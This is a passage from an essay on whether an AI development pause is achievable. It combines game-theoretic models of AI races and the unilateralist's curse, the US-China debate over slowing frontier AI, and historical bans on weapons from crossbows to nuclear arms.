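Few people would consider the end of civilisation less than 1.6 times as bad as a victory would be good, so on these assumptions a joint pause is in both states' interest. But the model makes pausing more attractive by assuming that a state that pauses can still build superintelligence first, and that its version is certain to be safe. An indefinite halt would not give any state that benefit.

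Roussel and colleagues think governments now expect more harm from losing control of AI than they once did, and cite President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety as part of their evidence. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, so the trend is less clear than they suggest.

Other researchers are divided. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), consider the race a "trust dilemma", another name for the stag hunt, because a race could also start a war or upset a country's own political system. Abraham, Kavner and Moon at RAND titled their paper after the bleaker game, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. Root, in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), adds shared dangers to a model of the race and concludes that these dangers could make cooperation possible.

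### Racing to the precipice

So far each side could only pause or race, but developers also choose how carefully to work. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model several teams that compete to build the first very powerful AI. They make these assumptions:

- Each team has a random level of skill between 0 and some maximum, *μ*.
- Each team chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
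- A team's score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins.
- The winner's AI works safely with probability *s*. Otherwise there is a disaster for everyone.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. The number *e* is enmity. At 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The teams then settle at a Nash equilibrium, where no team could do better by changing only its own safety level. If no team knows how skilled any team is, including itself, the equilibrium safety level is *s* = *μ*/(*en*) for *n* teams, up to a maximum of 1. A small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has. But a team with many rivals is less likely to win, so its own carelessness is less likely to cause the disaster and it has less reason to be careful.

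The formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive give these chances of disaster when *μ* is 2:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, more enmity makes disaster more likely, and more teams usually do too. But extra teams can make the race slightly safer if each team knows only its own skill and skill matters much more than cutting corners. With *μ* at 4 and enmity at 0.5, the risk falls from 4.7 per cent with two teams to 4.0 per cent with five. Only unskilled teams take risks in that case, and an unskilled team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

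Surprisingly, a race can become more dangerous when teams know more about each other. When everyone's skill is public, the leading team can take only as much care as its lead allows, so it has to cut corners if the second team is close behind. When nobody knows who is ahead, no team has that reason to hurry. Any agreement to pause would need inspections, which could reveal how close each country was to success. But a country in a stag hunt only needs to know whether its rival has stopped, and inspectors could in principle report that without revealing the rival's progress.

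In the model, every team keeps building and one of them always wins, so it leaves out the option that matters most for a halt, which is to stop. It also assumes that a team can make its AI completely safe by going slowly enough. If nobody knows how to do that at any speed, as Yudkowsky and Soares believe, a race between fewer, friendlier teams may still end in disaster.

### One optimist is enough

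Even without rivalry, a group of well-meaning people can do something that most of them oppose. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine several people who could each take some action alone. Each wants to act only if it would benefit everyone, but has to estimate the benefit and may get it wrong. Because one person is enough to act, the most optimistic person decides for the whole group.

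If *N* people independently judge whether a harmful action is good, and each has a probability *p* of wrongly deciding that it is, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. Suppose the action is moderately harmful, with a true value of −1, and people's errors are typically about 1 in either direction. A person acting alone would then go ahead 16 per cent of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one does so is about 50 per cent, and with twenty it is 97 per cent, even if none of them is selfish or unusually foolish.

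One example is the hydrogen bomb. Until the late 1970s, apparently only four governments knew how it worked, and all kept it secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, then pieced the mechanism together and published it because they thought nuclear secrecy was doing more harm than publication would.

Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas suggest that people who can each act alone should talk to each other first, become more cautious as the group grows, or leave the decision to the group or an existing institution. In their 2013 working paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse*, they calculate that letting the tallest person decide would remove most of the loss. Their more serious proposal is to follow laws and customs that discourage people from acting alone.

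The curse is weaker than the formula suggests if people know about it, because someone who notices that nobody else has acted can treat that as evidence against acting. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* makes this objection, which Bostrom and colleagues partly anticipate. People who defied the majority have also sometimes been right, and *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom and colleagues admit that past cases don't clearly support their principle.

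The unilateralist's curse applies to AI because one developer who underestimates the danger can build what all the others have declined to build. The same problem can block a treaty that every government must ratify, because one government that overestimates the treaty's drawbacks can refuse.

### Many builders

The same formula shows how much the number of competing builders matters when they are all trying to succeed. Suppose each has a fixed chance of success each year, independent of the others.

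| Builders | Yearly chance for each | Someone succeeds within a year | Within 10 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 10 | 2% | 18% | 87% | 99.8% |
| 2 | 10% | 19% | 88% | 99.8% |
| 2 | 2% | 4% | 33% | 70% |

If ten builders each have a 10 per cent chance of succeeding in any given year, the first success takes about a year and a half on average. With two builders at 2 per cent each, it takes about 25 years. Cutting the number of builders delays success about as much as cutting each builder's chance by the same factor. Doing both delays it by decades, though the chance that someone will have succeeded still grows with time.

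The formula also shows why stopping alone feels pointless. If one of the ten builders stops, the yearly chance falls only from 65 to 61 per cent. If one of the two slow builders stops, it halves, from 4 to 2 per cent. One developer's restraint achieves most when few others are left, or when that developer was much more likely to succeed than the rest.

Real builders copy each other's methods and hire each other's staff, so they are not independent. A leading company that stops publishing or selling its best models may slow its rivals too, so the table probably understates what stopping could achieve. If the company's staff and investors moved to a competitor, however, the table would overstate the effect.

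### The dilemma about China

Dario Amodei faces this problem as head of Anthropic, one of the companies building the most capable models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that developers must improve such models more slowly. He does not want to stop, partly because he thinks stopping would place AI "in the hands of authoritarian powers".

Amodei limits the slowdown to the size of the American lead, in a passage on China that *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes and criticises. He fears that if American companies gave up more than that, Chinese projects would overtake them, take the same risks with less care and perhaps "militarily dominate democracies". According to *AI“踩不踩刹车”，怎么都得扯上中国* (2026), an article from the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网), he told the American broadcaster CBS that everyone has an incentive to get ahead because the military advantage is so great.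 He also said that he did not know whether a common speed limit was possible but thought it worth trying.

His rule is much the same as the one the leading team follows in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, where the size of the team's lead determines how careful it can be. It also fits a case that Roussel and colleagues call "subversion", in which it makes sense for a cautious leader to pause and for the country behind it to race.

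Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he thinks Amodei never explains what counts as a lead. One country may have the best model while the other has more robots and factories, and a model that scores higher on tests does not win a war unless somebody uses it to make working weapons. This is a serious gap, since we can't estimate how much time is available for safety without measuring the lead. Bauschard is less convincing when he accuses Amodei of assuming that Chinese systems would obey their makers, because the passage he quotes mentions the danger that they would not.

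The former White House AI adviser David Sacks replied that OpenAI and Anthropic could slow down by themselves if they really thought their models were dangerous, Guancha reports. Trump opposed any slowdown and said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The commentator Elliot Leavy agreed with Trump in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (2026). China's commerce ministry also rejected Amodei's essay, in which he asked Washington to keep advanced chips from China, according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). If one side designs a slowdown to preserve its lead, the other side has little reason to join.

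Some people want to race for the sake of safety. In 2024 the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that a healthy American lead would leave time to "cash in" on safety work at the critical moment, and would let Washington negotiate from strength. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, object that he assumes China would neither attack first nor refuse the terms, and assumes that whoever governs the United States would use the lead for safety work. They and Bauschard both warn that Beijing could see an overwhelming American lead as a reason to act while it still can, perhaps against Taiwan, which makes much of the world's advanced chips.

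### Are the two countries racing?

In 2024 a commission advising the American Congress called for a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire human-level AI first. Rendall and colleagues find little sign that China's government has the same aim. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the politics of AI and concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They add that American policy is inconsistent, since Washington has allowed the chipmaker Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

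However, Eddie Wu, the head of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, has announced a plan to reach superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment, and in 2026 Chinese start-ups have been catching up with American models. Chinese and American companies are clearly competing. It is much less certain that China's leaders are trying to reach superintelligence first, though outsiders might not know if they were.

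A race isn't necessarily worth winning just because everyone is running. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) compares AI developers to cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies can. Nobody knows whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers, so seeing another city pull one in is a poor reason to do the same. In TIME in 2023, Grace compared the situation to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore, where one person sprints because he trusts himself to run more carefully than a rival.

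Grace's 2022 essay raises two further objections to the idea that a careful country has to keep up with a careless one. The first is that safety research can also make a rival's AI safer. In one of her models, the best response to an opponent who puts everything into speed is to work only on safety, because half of the benefit passes to the opponent's AI. This requires the opponent to use the research, which she admits might not happen. The second is that "we" in these discussions usually means the United States, but China could act too. If only fear of China keeps the United States from slowing down, China can get a slowdown by proposing one.

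### Races against an opponent who was not racing

The physicist Joseph Rotblat abandoned his own restraint because he mistakenly feared a German atomic bomb. According to Bostrom and colleagues, he realised in 1939 that splitting uranium might produce an explosion of unprecedented power, and resolved to tell nobody. When war broke out, he decided that the Germans were probably working on a bomb and shared his idea with other scientists, which helped to start the British project. He left the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, in late 1944 after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat. Almost everyone else stayed, and they tested the first bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered.

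The "missile gap" was a later mistake of the same kind. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, American politicians and Air Force officers warned that the Soviets would soon have hundreds of missiles able to reach the United States. John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. By September 1961, with the help of satellite photographs, American intelligence had cut its estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers, and the true number was probably about four. The United States was ahead but went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The Soviet Union built up its own force in turn and overtook the American total around 1970, so the imagined race became real. Rendall and colleagues fear that China will likewise start racing to develop AI because Americans insist that it already is.

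Governments also underestimate their rivals. In July 1949 American intelligence thought that the Soviet Union would most probably have its first atomic bomb in mid-1953, but the Soviet Union tested one the following month. A country that is unsure what its rival is doing can lose by racing when the rival is not, or by holding back when the rival has not stopped. Satellite photographs of missile launch sites settled that uncertainty in 1961, but photographs of data centres would settle it less easily for AI today.

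## Bans on weapons, kept and broken

Giving up a weapon is riskier than giving up most technologies, because a country that does so may later have to fight an enemy that kept it. Popes, shoguns and governments have still tried to ban weapons. Most of their rules covered less than people now remember, and few included a way for outsiders to check who was obeying them.

| Rule | Development and production | Possession | Use | Who checked |
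|---|---|---|---|---|
| Church ban on bows and crossbows, 1139 | Allowed | Allowed | Banned between Christians | Nobody |
| Tokugawa gun controls, 1600s | Licensed | Licensed | Banned in private quarrels | Officials and villages |
| Hague declaration on gas shells, 1899 | Allowed | Allowed | Banned between members | Nobody |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Banned | Banned | Already banned by a 1925 treaty | Nobody |
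| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Banned | Banned | Banned | International inspectors |
| Protocol on blinding lasers, 1995 | Allowed | Allowed | Banned | Nobody |
| Landmine treaty, 1997 | Banned | Banned | Banned | Mostly governments' own reports |

### Crossbows

In 1139 the Second Lateran Council, a gathering of Catholic bishops in Rome, forbade "that murderous art of crossbowmen and archers, which is hateful to God". Offenders faced anathema, a solemn form of expulsion from the Church. But the rule covered only fighting between Christians. Crusaders could still shoot Muslims, so rulers had a lawful reason to keep buying crossbows and training men to use them, and those men were also available for wars at home.

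A few rulers may have obeyed the ban. Reference works quoted on History Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site, list the German king Conrad III and the rulers of Flanders, though a contributor there thinks the Flemish rule was about safety inside towns. The Polish study *Zakaz używania łuku i kuszy w średniowiecznej myśli Kościoła katolickiego o wojnie* finds that the ban seems to have had no great effect. Richard I of England, who employed many crossbowmen, died of a crossbow wound in 1199. At most, use stopped in one or two places for a few years, and nobody stopped making or owning the weapons.

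### Japan's guns

The story that Japan gave up the gun is much better known, and mostly wrong. Noel Perrin, who taught English at Dartmouth College, told it in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979). As Kirkus Reviews summarised his account that year, Japanese firearms were arguably better than European ones in the late sixteenth century, but the Japanese gave up guns for over 200 years after 1637. Perrin offered this as a model for controlling nuclear weapons, in a passage quoted by the Nippon Foundation. He also thought it proved that an economy can prosper without growth, but Watt (1979), in *A Giant Step Back*, saw no such proof. The list of cases that Maas published on Verfassungsblog still includes a "250-year Tokugawa Shogunate firearms ban".

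Japanese historians have rejected Perrin's account since the 1980s, and *Giving Up the Gun?* (Enomoto, 2018) sets out their evidence. In 1687 villagers in Matsumoto, one of Japan's lordships, owned more than 1,000 guns, while the local warriors had 200. The 955 households on Shiiba mountain had 436 guns in 1745 and 586 in 1836. After the Amakusa uprising of 1637–38, one lord confiscated 324 guns from the surviving rebels, but his successor promptly gave them back.

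Gun manufacture did decline. Gunsmiths needed official approval to sell their guns, and output in Sakai, a centre of the trade, fell from 3,883 guns in 1653 to about 500 a year or fewer around 1700. With so few permitted customers, the smiths had little reason to improve their designs. But perhaps 150,000 to 200,000 guns remained in circulation. According to *Tools and regalia* (Galindo García, 2026), their role ranged from tool to symbol of rank, depending on who owned them.

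People also largely stopped shooting each other. Enomoto describes an informal bargain that lords and villagers would not use guns against each other. Villagers brought guns to protests but fired them as signals. The bargain held because a strong government had ended a century of civil war and punished private violence severely.

So the Japanese kept their guns, made fewer of them and rarely used them on people. Even this is a doubtful example of restraint by AI Impacts' standard, which excludes self-preservation, because the shoguns were protecting themselves against rebellious lords. They could also safely let their weapons fall behind while no foreign power was threatening them, but that ended when Perry's warships arrived in 1853.

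### Gas shells

At a peace conference in The Hague in 1899, governments promised not to use projectiles whose "sole object" was to spread suffocating or harmful gases. The one-page *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases* does not limit research, manufacture or storage, and sets up no way to check compliance. It applies only to wars between its members, and stops binding them if a non-member joins the war.

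On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German troops opened 5,730 cylinders and let the wind carry about 150 tonnes of chlorine into the Allied trenches. The attack avoided the wording of the ban because cylinders are not projectiles, according to EU Non-Proliferation eLearning's *Evolution of the norm against chemical weapons*. That may not have been the aim, since the Germans had already tried shells, against the Russians among others, and turned to other methods because the chemicals in them had not worked, according to 1914-1918-online's *Gas Warfare*.

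German lawyers later also relied on the words "sole object", arguing that a shell was legal if it scattered metal fragments along with the gas. The legal historian Miloš Vec (2017) notes that a separate Hague rule banned poison in general. He also found that both sides defended their gas attacks as reprisals for the other's, which only makes sense if they thought gas was illegal. Official protests were surprisingly rare. In February 1918, nearly three years after Ypres, the Red Cross appealed to the warring powers to stop using gas.

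Two days after the attack, the German officer Rudolf Binding predicted in his diary that the world would "rage about it first and then imitate us". The old rule still had some influence, since the British cabinet needed several meetings to approve retaliation, but British troops released chlorine at Loos that September. By the end of the war, gas shells, which the declaration had banned, made up about half of German artillery ammunition, a third of French and a quarter of British. The declaration had only ever restrained the use of such weapons, and that restraint had collapsed.

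In 1925 governments tried again with the Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. Many reserved the right to retaliate with the same weapons, so they kept their stocks. Italy used mustard gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s and Japan used gas in China, but in the Second World War the main opponents in Europe did not use gas against each other on the battlefield.

Respect for the law explains only part of this. In July 1944 Churchill was keen to use gas against Germany, and his military chiefs talked him out of it. The historian Ulf Schmidt suspects that they exaggerated how ready Britain was, to reassure Churchill while advising him against an attack. Germany had nerve agents, which were far deadlier than anything the Allies had, and the Allies knew almost nothing about them. Hitler's advisers told him that the Allies probably had nerve agents too. This false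 belief probably helped to prevent a German attack, whereas false beliefs about a rival drove the race for the atomic bomb.

### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 was the first treaty to ban a whole class of weapons. Its members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire germs and toxins for hostile purposes. They may still study dangerous germs to make vaccines and defences. Britain had proposed the treaty, and President Nixon cleared the way for it in 1969 when he ended the American programme without waiting for other countries. American officials doubted that germs were much use to a country with nuclear weapons, because germs act slowly and can spread back to the side that released them.

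Trager (2022), in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, thinks governments' low opinion of the weapon made the treaty possible. It also explains, in Trager's view, why the treaty has no inspectors, since governments saw less need to monitor a weapon they did not much want. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

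Soviet leaders thought biological weapons were worth having, and within about two years of signing the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention they set up Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drug and vaccine business. Together with military laboratories, it employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed bad meat, and outsiders argued for over a decade about whether that was true. The first detailed account of the programme came from Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of a Biopreparat institute, who defected to Britain in 1989. In 1992 President Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed.

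Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, had believed the Americans were cheating too. In December 1991 he toured former American weapons sites, found no sign of a programme, and soon emigrated to the United States. Inspections could have shown him this twenty years earlier. British and American experts also visited some Russian sites in the early 1990s, but Russia never opened its military laboratories to them. The US State Department says Russia has an offensive programme today, which Russia denies.

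From 1995, members negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations of relevant laboratories, visits to them and investigations of suspected cheating. The American government rejected the draft in July 2001, when it was about 200 pages long. It argued that inspectors would miss a determined cheat but expose the secrets of drug companies and of its own defensive research. The first objection was serious, because the tanks that grow bacteria for vaccines can also grow them for weapons, and a cheat can grow a large supply from a small sample instead of keeping a large stockpile. But the draft would have made it harder to hide a programme as big as the Soviet one. Members have not agreed on a replacement.

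In 2022 members of the Biological Weapons Convention set up a working group to strengthen it. The group's seven topics include compliance and verification (CBW Events, 2026), and its mandate allows for "possible legally-binding measures" (United Nations, 2026). In February 2026 delegates were still going through draft paragraphs on compliance (CBW Events, 2026). The tenth session opened in Geneva on 7 December. In a video message, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told delegates that the convention still provides no way to verify compliance and that AI is making biological weapons easier to develop (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026). In *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, Khotcholava (2026) wants new measures to cover threats to farming and equipment as well.

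Despite its weaknesses, the convention may have achieved a good deal. Many people feared that biological weapons would become widespread. They have not, and CBW Events gives the convention much of the credit. Trager points out that scientists cannot admit to working on such weapons and that only Syria has recently claimed to have any. He concedes that nobody can be sure what countries would have built without the convention. The low opinion of biological weapons that made the ban possible would also have kept many countries from wanting them.

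Open development and possession have stopped almost everywhere, but one of the countries that mattered most continued secret development on a vast scale for nearly two decades after the treaty was signed. This might count as a success if the goal is only to reduce the number of countries with a dangerous technology, but it is an alarming precedent if a single violation could be fatal.

### Chemical weapons

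The Chemical Weapons Convention, signed in 1993 and in effect since 1997, does have inspectors. Trager argues that armies considered gas more useful on the battlefield than germs, so they wanted more assurance that others had given it up. By 1993 the Cold War was over, and Iraq had recently killed thousands of Iranians and Kurds with gas.

Members declare their weapons and the factories that made them, and must destroy both. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) watches the destruction and inspects ordinary chemical plants that handle substances on the treaty's lists. Any member can demand a short-notice challenge inspection of a suspicious site in another member's territory, though none ever has.

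The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids the loopholes of 1899 by defining the banned weapons by purpose. Toxic chemicals count as weapons unless their owner intends them for a permitted use and holds only as much as that use requires. Chlorine is therefore legal for treating water but not for filling bombs, and the ban also covers any poison invented in the future. The biological convention takes the same approach, which diplomats call the "general purpose criterion". The Trench, a website on disarmament, traces it to a draft treaty of the early 1930s.

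Eight countries declared stockpiles of chemical weapons totalling 72,304 tonnes. Russia had about 40,000 tonnes and finished destroying them in 2017. The United States had about 28,000 and destroyed the last of them, in a rocket filled with the nerve agent sarin, in Kentucky on 7 July 2023. Both countries finished years late, partly because burning or neutralising old nerve agents near people's homes is slow and unpopular. But inspectors saw the weapons destroyed, and rebuilding such stocks would take far longer than taking them out of storage.

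The inspectors could only count what governments declared. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. It gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Investigators later concluded that its air force had dropped sarin and chlorine on Syrian towns in 2017 and 2018. The OPCW's council held Syria responsible by 29 votes to 3, with 9 abstentions, according to Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*. In 2021 the members imposed a mild penalty, suspending Syria's voting rights. After rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, the new government let inspectors search for what he had hidden.

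Russia also seems to have kept some of its chemical weapons. In 2018, a few months after Russia finished destroying its declared stocks, somebody poisoned the former spy Sergei Skripal in England with Novichok, a nerve agent that Soviet chemists had developed. The British government blamed Russian military intelligence, but Moscow denies involvement. North Korea has never joined the convention, and in 2017 its agents apparently killed the half-brother of its leader, Kim Jong Un, with the nerve agent VX.

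Possession has therefore fallen enormously, and large-scale use in war has become rare, but neither has stopped. Research continues legally. In *Ethics of Chemical Weapons Research*, Schummer (2018) notes that many laboratories do it and considers it morally wrong. The convention lets each member keep up to a tonne of the most dangerous agents for purposes such as testing gas masks and antidotes. A government that wanted chemical weapons again would have to rebuild factories, but the chemistry is already known.

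### Blinding lasers

The ban on blinding lasers came closest to being a ban in advance. In the other cases, armies already had the weapon. By the early 1990s several countries were working on portable lasers that could damage soldiers' eyes from a distance, and in 1995 a Chinese company offered one for sale. Sweden and the Red Cross had campaigned against such weapons since the 1980s. They argued that blinding people for life was cruel even by the standards of war, and that blinded soldiers would need care for decades.

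The American military at first opposed a ban on blinding lasers, then changed its mind. In October 1995 governments adopted a protocol to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on especially cruel or indiscriminate arms. The protocol forbids the use and transfer of laser weapons specifically designed to cause "permanent blindness to unenhanced vision", meaning the naked eye or an eye with ordinary glasses. The United States cancelled one of its main laser weapon programmes the same month. No army is known to have used blinding lasers widely since.

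The protocol still allows countries to develop and own blinding lasers, and nobody inspects them. It also permits lasers that dazzle people temporarily, measure distances, guide bombs or destroy drones, even if they sometimes blind someone by accident. So research on military lasers continued with very little interruption, although blinding lasers were never widely deployed and were hardly used.

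Campaigners against autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision, often cite the protocol as proof that a weapon can be banned before it is used in war. The American law professor Rebecca Crootof argued in 2015 that it is a poor precedent. Armies had other ways to disable an enemy soldier, so they lost little by giving up blinding lasers, but they expect autonomy to be very useful. Autonomy is also harder to define, because it comes in degrees and many existing weapons already have some.

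According to Trager, governments later discussed autonomous weapons under the same UN convention for eight years, and in December 2021 barely managed to agree on ten more days of talks. This supports Crootof fairly directly. The laser ban does show that governments can act before a weapon spreads, but they had very little at stake militarily in that case.

### Landmines

In 1997, governments agreed to ban anti-personnel mines, which explode when someone steps on or near them. The mines were cheap, familiar and already in the ground in dozens of countries. In the 1990s they were killing or maiming thousands of civilians every year, often long after the wars had ended. The Red Cross and a large coalition of charities wanted a ban, and Canada arranged talks outside the UN's usual forums so that no great power could block the result.

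The Mine Ban Treaty forbids developing, making, storing, transferring and using antipersonnel mines. Members report each year on their stocks and on clearance, and can send a fact-finding mission if they suspect a violation, but the treaty has no permanent inspectors. More than 160 countries joined, and they destroyed over 55 million stored mines. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan never joined, which fits Trager's rule that "arms control does not happen when it limits the power of the powerful".

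Russia used mines on a huge scale after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Ukraine, a member of the treaty, received American mines in 2024. In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended leaving the treaty, saying that military threats to countries bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly. Finland announced in April that it also planned to leave. All five gave formal notice that summer, and their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026.

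The treaty allowed them to leave. A member can withdraw six months after giving notice, but if it is at war when that period ends, it stays bound until the war is over. Ukraine could not leave for that reason, so it announced that it was suspending the treaty, although the treaty has no provision for suspension.

The countries that left the treaty had joined when a Russian attack seemed unlikely and mines seemed to offer them little. Once the threat grew, they valued mines more, while the humanitarian case against them stayed the same. The treaty failed first in the countries with the strongest military reason to want mines, and members far from Russia have mostly stayed.

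Leaving the treaty was quicker than rebuilding a stockpile of mines. Finland had destroyed about a million of them by the end of 2015, so it could not take them out of storage when it decided to leave. But mines are simple to make, and before their withdrawals took effect, Finland and Lithuania were already planning to produce them again.

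## Nuclear weapons: spread slowed, development not stopped

Nuclear weapons are much harder to make than landmines, because producing their fissile material takes years and a large industrial plant. Both sides of the AI debate use them as a main example. People who think nobody can stop a decisive technology point to the roughly 12,000 warheads in the world, and their opponents reply that only nine countries own them. *Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, draws lessons from a failed American plan of 1946 and from later limits on American and Soviet missiles.

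### The Baruch Plan

In January 1946, five months after Hiroshima, the UN General Assembly set up a commission on atomic energy. Only the United States had the bomb at the time. A State Department committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, advised by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, wrote a proposal that assumed inspections alone could never catch a determined cheat. It therefore called for an international Atomic Development Authority to own the world's uranium and run every plant that could contribute to a bomb. The authority would spread those plants among many countries, so that if the arrangement collapsed and governments seized the plants on their territory, none would start far ahead. Countries could still run power stations on fuel "denatured" to make it useless for weapons, though denaturing later turned out to be impossible.

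Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman chose largely because Congress would accept him, presented a harsher version to the UN on 14 June. He told the delegates they had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams 2005). Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, responded with a plan that put the steps in nearly the opposite order.

| | Baruch's plan | Gromyko's plan |
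|---|---|---|
| First step | A survey of Soviet resources | A treaty banning atomic weapons |
| American bombs | Given up at the end | Destroyed within three months |
| Most dangerous plants | Run by the international authority | Left with governments |
| Punishment for cheating | "Immediate, swift, and sure", possibly by atomic attack | Under each country's own laws |
| Security Council veto | Abolished for atomic matters | Kept |

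In December the commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) argue in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that any of several causes could have defeated the plan. One was the order of its steps. Truman's commerce secretary, Henry Wallace, complained that the Soviets held only two cards, their uranium deposits and the state of their research, and that Baruch wanted to see both before deciding whether to play.

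Inspection was another obstacle, since any survey thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have shown their bombers where to strike. Soviet leaders had reason to worry, because several American generals favoured a preventive attack, and even the pacifist Bertrand Russell wanted the United States to threaten one.

Neither government much wanted the deal. Stalin had committed himself to a Soviet bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. American officials thought they had plenty of time before the Soviets could build one. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, wrote in 1948 that Soviet industry was like an oxcart beside an automobile. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

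Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have saved the Baruch Plan, and think it would have taken a much larger change, such as Stalin's death in 1945 or two rivals of equal strength. They may well be right, though they admit that this is a single case and that one large shock could have changed the outcome. They are surprised by how far the idea got. The United States had a monopoly on the most powerful weapon in history and formally offered to hand it over, although the terms allowed it to withdraw after seeing the Soviet survey. The UN dissolved the commission in 1952, and five years later governments founded the much weaker International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to the 2026 essay *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*.

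### Test bans

Tests were easier to restrict than ownership because a large explosion is hard to hide. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test was more than twice as powerful as its designers expected. Its fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat and one of the crew died, which set off a worldwide campaign against testing.

A moratorium stopped American, British and Soviet nuclear tests for just under three years from November 1958, but it did not stop the three countries' work on new weapons. They paused testing while they negotiated, without a treaty, and France, which took no part, tested its first bomb in 1960. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961 and within two months had set off the largest bomb ever exploded, so its designers had clearly kept working during the moratorium.

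In August 1963 the same three governments signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which forbids tests in the air, in space and under water. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on how many inspections they needed to tell a small explosion from an earthquake. The United States wanted seven a year and the Soviet Union offered three. The treaty greatly reduced fallout, but about two-thirds of all American tests took place after it.

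A complete ban on nuclear tests, signed in 1996, has never taken effect because the United States and China, among others, have not ratified it. Even so, North Korea is the only country known to have tested a bomb between 1999 and the end of 2025. The older nuclear powers gave up less than this suggests, since they already had proven designs and could use computer simulations to maintain their weapons.

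### The bargain of 1968

In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy said that "15 or 20 or 25 nations" might have them in the 1970s. The main response was the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which governments signed in 1968 and which took effect in 1970. It has 191 members, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026).

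The treaty lets members that had exploded a bomb before 1967 keep their weapons for now, but requires them to pursue disarmament. All other members promise never to acquire any, and in return they get access to peaceful nuclear technology. Any member can leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests.

| Country | First test or weapon | Position on the treaty |
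|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | Built before the treaty |
| Soviet Union | 1949 | Built before the treaty |
| Britain | 1952 | Built before the treaty |
| France | 1960 | Built before the treaty |
| China | 1964 | Built before the treaty |
| Israel | About 1967, never announced | Never joined |
| India | 1974 | Never joined |
| South Africa | Around 1980 | Joined in 1991, after dismantling its bombs |
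| Pakistan | 1980s, tested in 1998 | Never joined |
| North Korea | 2006 | Announced that it was leaving in 2003 |

### Counting the material

A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind that sustains a chain reaction, and a weapon usually needs about 90 per cent. Enriching uranium that far takes thousands of centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas to separate the lighter atoms. Plutonium forms inside reactors, and extracting it requires a chemical plant with heavy shielding.

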